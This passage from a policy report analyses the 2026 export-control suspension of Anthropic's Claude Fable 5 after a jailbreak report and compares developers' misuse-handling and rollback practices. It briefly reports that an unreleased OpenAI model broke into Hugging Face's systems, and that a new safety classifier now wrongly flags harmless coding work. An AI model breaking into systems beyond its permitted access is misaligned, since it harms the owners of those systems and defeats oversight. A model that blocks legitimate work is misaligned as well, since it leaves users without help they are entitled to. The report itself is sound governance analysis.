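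Fable stayed blocked for four more days. When the controls were lifted on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is surprising because the executive order issued four weeks earlier had set up only a voluntary scheme.

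Fable returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services "as quickly as possible" but gave no date. Subscribers to most plans could use Fable for up to half of their weekly usage until 7 July, after which they needed credits. Glasswing partners outside the US were still waiting for Mythos 5.

The main technical change was a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that known technique. The safeguards already had a wide safety margin, and by Anthropic's own account the reported behaviour was never dangerous, but the classifier now interrupts programmers more often by flagging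 harmless coding and debugging.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to stop the model. This is possible because strong safeguards can still have a gap. However, the assessment comes to the public through Anthropic, which had good reason to present it favourably.

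Besides reporting jailbreaks and misuse, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help with testing. It will also set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide security standard. Lutnick had already written on 26 June that the company would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he did not elaborate, so the public may not know everything Anthropic agreed to.

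### How well the withdrawal worked

The withdrawal went well technically. Anthropic cut off users' access to Fable less than five hours after receiving the letter. OpenAI had taken about a day to roll back GPT-4o, although switching a model off is simpler than replacing it without interrupting the service. Opus 4.8 was already running, so most customers had an alternative.

It was much less successful at limiting harm to people who had done nothing wrong. The government restricted access by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone would misuse a model. The order covered a Canadian lawyer but not an American criminal. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the problem to the purpose of export controls, which is to regulate what crosses a border. Fable's weights stayed in the US while people all over the world used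 the service.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to draw up a list of essential users in advance, and one would have helped here. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June was in effect such a list, but it came two weeks too late. Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were, and the government could have exempted them on the first night.

The government and Anthropic also had no agreed way to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Each could insist on its own view, and the government's prevailed because it had legal power. This could happen again in a worse form. If a company's private call can trigger a withdrawal before anyone checks its claim against a common standard, some firms may be tempted to report a rival's minor weaknesses as emergencies, and others may keep quiet about serious weaknesses for fear of the government's response.

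Defenders of the order argue that the government could not wait for certainty. One of the two readings in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* treats a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, because it stops the possible spread of a dangerous ability before the technical argument is settled. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

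Some critics accept that the government should have such a power. Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair legal process, but warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting frontier models may sometimes be warranted, but only with clear rules and consistent standards. He also suspected that the administration's hostility towards Anthropic had played a part. Moussouris called the controls "heavy handed" and "misguided".

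Suspending a model first and checking the evidence later is justified for a day or two, which is long enough to read the report and try the same tasks on competing models. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already found other public models that could discover the flaws, and CAISI could have checked this quickly. An 18-day suspension is much harder to justify, especially when the letter set no date for a review. Anthropic could have made the order unnecessary by voluntarily pausing Fable on the afternoon of 12 June, but it would have had to ask customers to accept the disruption without knowing what evidence the government had.

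### Consequences up to December 2026

*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government rescinded the directive. No court ruled on the order in that case, so the Commerce Department can still use the same theory again. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of ...". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy in private letters to single companies.

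On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI did this at the government's request and called the arrangement a short-term step. At the time of the executive order, one person told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and it might have led to the same result without the Fable dispute. But a government request carries more weight two weeks after a competitor has lost its best model.

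Anthropic continued to keep its public and restricted models separate. On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safety interventions to everyone, and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In November, BIS published a rule on remote access to computing power. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a certain amount of remote computing to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November and formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced models. The licence requirement applies to shipments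 of hardware, so BIS did not have to decide whether a person who uses a model from abroad is receiving an export. If BIS wanted to stop another hosted model, it would probably have to send another private letter.

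## How company practice compares with the proposals

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in less than five hours, although its main safety policy contains no procedure for withdrawing a model. Anyone who compared companies only by their published policies would miss this ability, and could also credit a company for a plan it ignores.

Comparing companies with the UK list of 2023 takes several kinds of evidence. A published policy shows what a company has told the public to expect. A reported figure, such as Anthropic's half-yearly count of bans, shows that the company carries out a measure and keeps records of it, though outsiders usually can't check the number. An observed event, such as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, shows that the company has successfully carried out a measure at least once. Outside tests are the strongest evidence, but so far they have mainly covered filters, not appeals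 or rollback plans.

Silence proves very little. A company might rehearse a shutdown every month and never mention it.

### What the safety frameworks commit companies to

Most large Western developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt its plans to deploy a model. These conditions mainly concern the decision to release. A promise to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready does not cover what the company will do if those safeguards fail after release.

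The companies' commitments also vary in firmness. In the versions METR surveyed in December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it does not deploy models with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" of a model that poses a critical risk it can't mitigate. Amazon wrote that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, which leaves Amazon to decide what is appropriate. Microsoft rates each dangerous capability from low to critical by qualitative criteria, to stay flexible. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which does not commit it to using any of them.

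Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its current protections. These include bug bounties, access controls for trusted users, and classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic addresses less extreme misuse, such as fraud, in its usage policy instead.

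Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer be able to detect violations quickly and act on them, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. If it departs from the safeguards it has described, it will usually disclose this in its next risk report. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the public might not learn of weaker monitoring for half a year. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy has no withdrawal procedure for the firm to check.

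Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Since February 2026 its commitment to delay has been weaker and has depended on competitors. It applies, for example, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

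A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. For less capable models, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

When OpenAI updated its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it had not yet specified its responses to the highest level of danger, "Critical", according to the outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. By August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an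 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) stressed monitoring and containment during training, before customers use the models.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers, among other things, how the company responds to safety incidents. Anthropic explains in *Voluntary Commitments* that this framework serves California's SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice. Like Anthropic, it keeps practices that go beyond legal requirements in its older framework. SB 53's penalties probably don't apply to promises made only in the voluntary documents.

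The large Chinese developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found no full safety framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In FLI's survey, Z.ai said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but hadn't published it, because the field was changing quickly. Z.ai's main obligations to act against misusers come from Chinese law.

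Google DeepMind told FLI that it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. A company that promised less can finish sooner, so these self-assessments don't show which company protects the public best.

### The UK list, demand by demand

The table compares six developers' practices with the UK government's main demands. "Yes" means that a detailed policy, a figure, an event or an outside test documents the practice. "Partly" means that the evidence covers only part of the demand, or that the company only says it complies. "Legal duty" means that Chinese law requires the step, which doesn't prove that the company takes it. "Not found" means that the FLI and METR surveys and the policies and incidents already discussed contain no evidence of the practice. The year shown is the year of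 the evidence.

| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on misuse | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 | Partly, 2025 | Not found | Not found |
| Published log retention | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 | Yes, 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Input and output filters | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Partly, 2025 | Partly, 2025 | Partly, 2025 | Not found |
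| Graduated restrictions | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Partly, 2024 | Not found | Partly, 2026 | Legal duty, 2023 |
| Appeals | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Partly, 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| KYC checks | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Legal duty, 2023 |
| Protocol for telling authorities | Partly, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Partly, 2025 | Not found | Not found | Legal duty, 2023 |
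| Ability to roll back or withdraw a model | Yes, 2026 | Yes, 2025 | Not found | Partly, 2022 | Partly, 2026 | Partly, 2026 |
| Dry runs | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly, 2026 |
| Named approvals and timeframes | Partly, 2026 | Partly, 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly, 2026 |
| False-positive rates | Partly, 2026 | Partly, 2026 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

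Anthropic and OpenAI account for 15 of the 17 entries marked "yes". They publish more than the others, but journalists and researchers also study them more closely, so evidence about them is easier to find. The gap between them and Google or xAI may therefore be smaller than it looks. A "yes" also doesn't mean a company does the task well. For example, OpenAI has a documented appeals process, but some users claim it rejected their appeals within minutes.

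Microsoft and Amazon are hard to fit into such a table because FLI doesn't grade them, METR examined only their frontier frameworks, and both companies also host other companies' models. Amazon's cloud service publishes its abuse-detection methods and retention terms, but these cover its role as a host and give little information about how Amazon would withdraw a model of its own.

Several "partly" entries need explaining. Meta regularly reports on influence operations and other abuse of its social networks, but in November 2025 Future of Life Institute (2025) found no such reports on its frontier AI models. Google's general terms let people appeal the loss of a Google account, but they weren't written for misuse of Gemini. xAI has threatened users with suspension and restricted one feature of Grok. These steps fall short of a graduated system of sanctions or a rollback. Meta's entry for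 withdrawal is based on Galactica.

The companies also have different policies on notifying the authorities. OpenAI has a published threshold for police referrals, while Anthropic's privacy policy only permits them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, according to FLI, the company aims to share information with governments if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This concerns dangerous models and would not settle what Google does about a Gemini user who describes plans for a shooting.

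Evidence on false positives is limited, even from the two companies that publish any. Anthropic's figures for its experimental classifiers count all refused traffic, not only harmless requests. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from an outside test on selected biology requests rather than from ordinary use.

### What companies claim about emergencies

The UK list gives no deadline for rollback, but FLI asked companies in its survey whether they could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year, and whether they could restrict single abilities, such as web browsing, just as reliably. It also asked whether they had run a live drill in the past year, and whether they had a 24-hour line to government agencies and a written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

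Z.ai ticked every item. If its answers are true, it appears better prepared than any other company that replied. But the answers don't show how the drill went or how long the rollback took, and the Future of Life Institute published no supporting evidence. Z.ai also releases the weights of many of its models, and a rollback doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI answered in its own words. It said it can roll back models and restrict their functions worldwide, and has response leads, on-call staff and thresholds for escalating an incident. It cited the GPT-4o rollback as proof. An actual rollback is better evidence than a ticked box, but this one took about 24 hours, twice FLI's limit. It was also more than 13 months old when FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it can't count as a test within the past year. OpenAI had given nearly the same answer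 for the previous edition of the index. It did not mention a live drill or identify who can order a withdrawal.

Anthropic referred FLI to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its compliance framework and its transparency pages. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions on risk assessments and the resulting deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because competitors' models already pose similar risks. This procedure is for decisions based on a written report and does not establish whether the security lead may switch off a model in an out-of-hours emergency.

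The published survey contains no answer from Google DeepMind or Meta to its question about emergencies. FLI's reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives, and they urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. The people responsible for revenue at all three leading companies may therefore also make the final decision on whether to halt a deployment.

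### Earlier scorecards

At the time of the 2023 summit, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge reviewed the policies that companies had published for it. That review is the closest precedent for a comparison with the UK list, but the policies are now mainly of historical interest. Of the twelve frameworks METR later surveyed, only Anthropic's existed at the time.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on the promises they made from July 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as neglect. The study has little bearing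 on bans or rollback, because the White House promises did not include preventing and monitoring misuse.

METR counted whether each framework contains an element, such as a condition for halting deployment. This makes its survey easy to check, but a vague sentence counts as much as a precise commitment. The count also goes out of date quickly. It includes the version of Anthropic's policy from before the 2026 rewrite, and by July 2026 FLI had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. METR also has a stake in the subject, since it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

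FLI's index is broader and depends more on judgement. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and FLI averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | B+ |
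| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The broad ranking agrees with the table of UK demands in that Anthropic and OpenAI document the most. Small differences, such as Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud, mean little. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after FLI added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so its grade might have changed even if its conduct had not.

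Some of the indicators are also open to dispute, such as whether a company answered FLI's own survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which FLI organised. A company can do neither and still handle misuse well. No indicator specifically measures appeals, wrongful bans or false positives, so a company could improve its grade without treating innocent users any better. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in practice.

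### Why the gaps are where they are

Developers tend to document what users and the public will notice anyway. Companies have to explain blocked answers, warnings and appeal forms because users see them, and reports on the spies and fraudsters they catch are good publicity. Outsiders don't see shutdown drills or lists of who may approve withdrawing a model, so developers tend to document these less.

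Legal duties also lead companies to publish documents. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Within about seven months Anthropic and OpenAI had published compliance frameworks for the new laws. Neither California's law nor the EU's safety chapter calls for an error rate for account bans or a public rollback deadline, and no company has provided either voluntarily.

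But the same laws can make companies cautious about what they publish. SB 53 makes companies answerable for their published commitments, which is partly why Anthropic supported it, though a company's lawyers might respond by leaving out any rollback deadline. This caution could explain why companies separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones, but they may also do so simply because different laws use different definitions.

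Competition seems a likelier reason for the missing false-positive rates than cost or secrecy. Reviewing 1,000 blocked requests at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's work, and an overall rate would hardly help an attacker. But the first company to publish a rate would give its rivals a number to advertise against, while its own customers would have nothing to compare it with. A common method and publication date would remove most of that disadvantage.

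Dry runs are a burden, though a smaller one if they involve only a small share of traffic. Developers could disclose that a drill took place and how long each step took without revealing a weakness. The case for secrecy is stronger for the exact triggers. An attacker who knew that a model shuts down when complaints reach 3% could stay just below that level, or file false complaints to take the service offline. A company could still give the triggers to a regulator or auditor and publish only roles and deadlines.

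The best evidence that competition is a cause concerns pausing, because companies admit that competition affects their decisions about it. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI would do so only if the overall level of risk did not increase. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets FLI's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

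Anthropic's argument has some force against a long, unilateral halt to development, but it is a much weaker reason for not publishing a rollback plan. A developer that withdraws one model for two days to fix a jailbreak loses some sales, but it can keep training its next model and does not lose its place in the field. Anthropic released two new models within three months of Fable's return.
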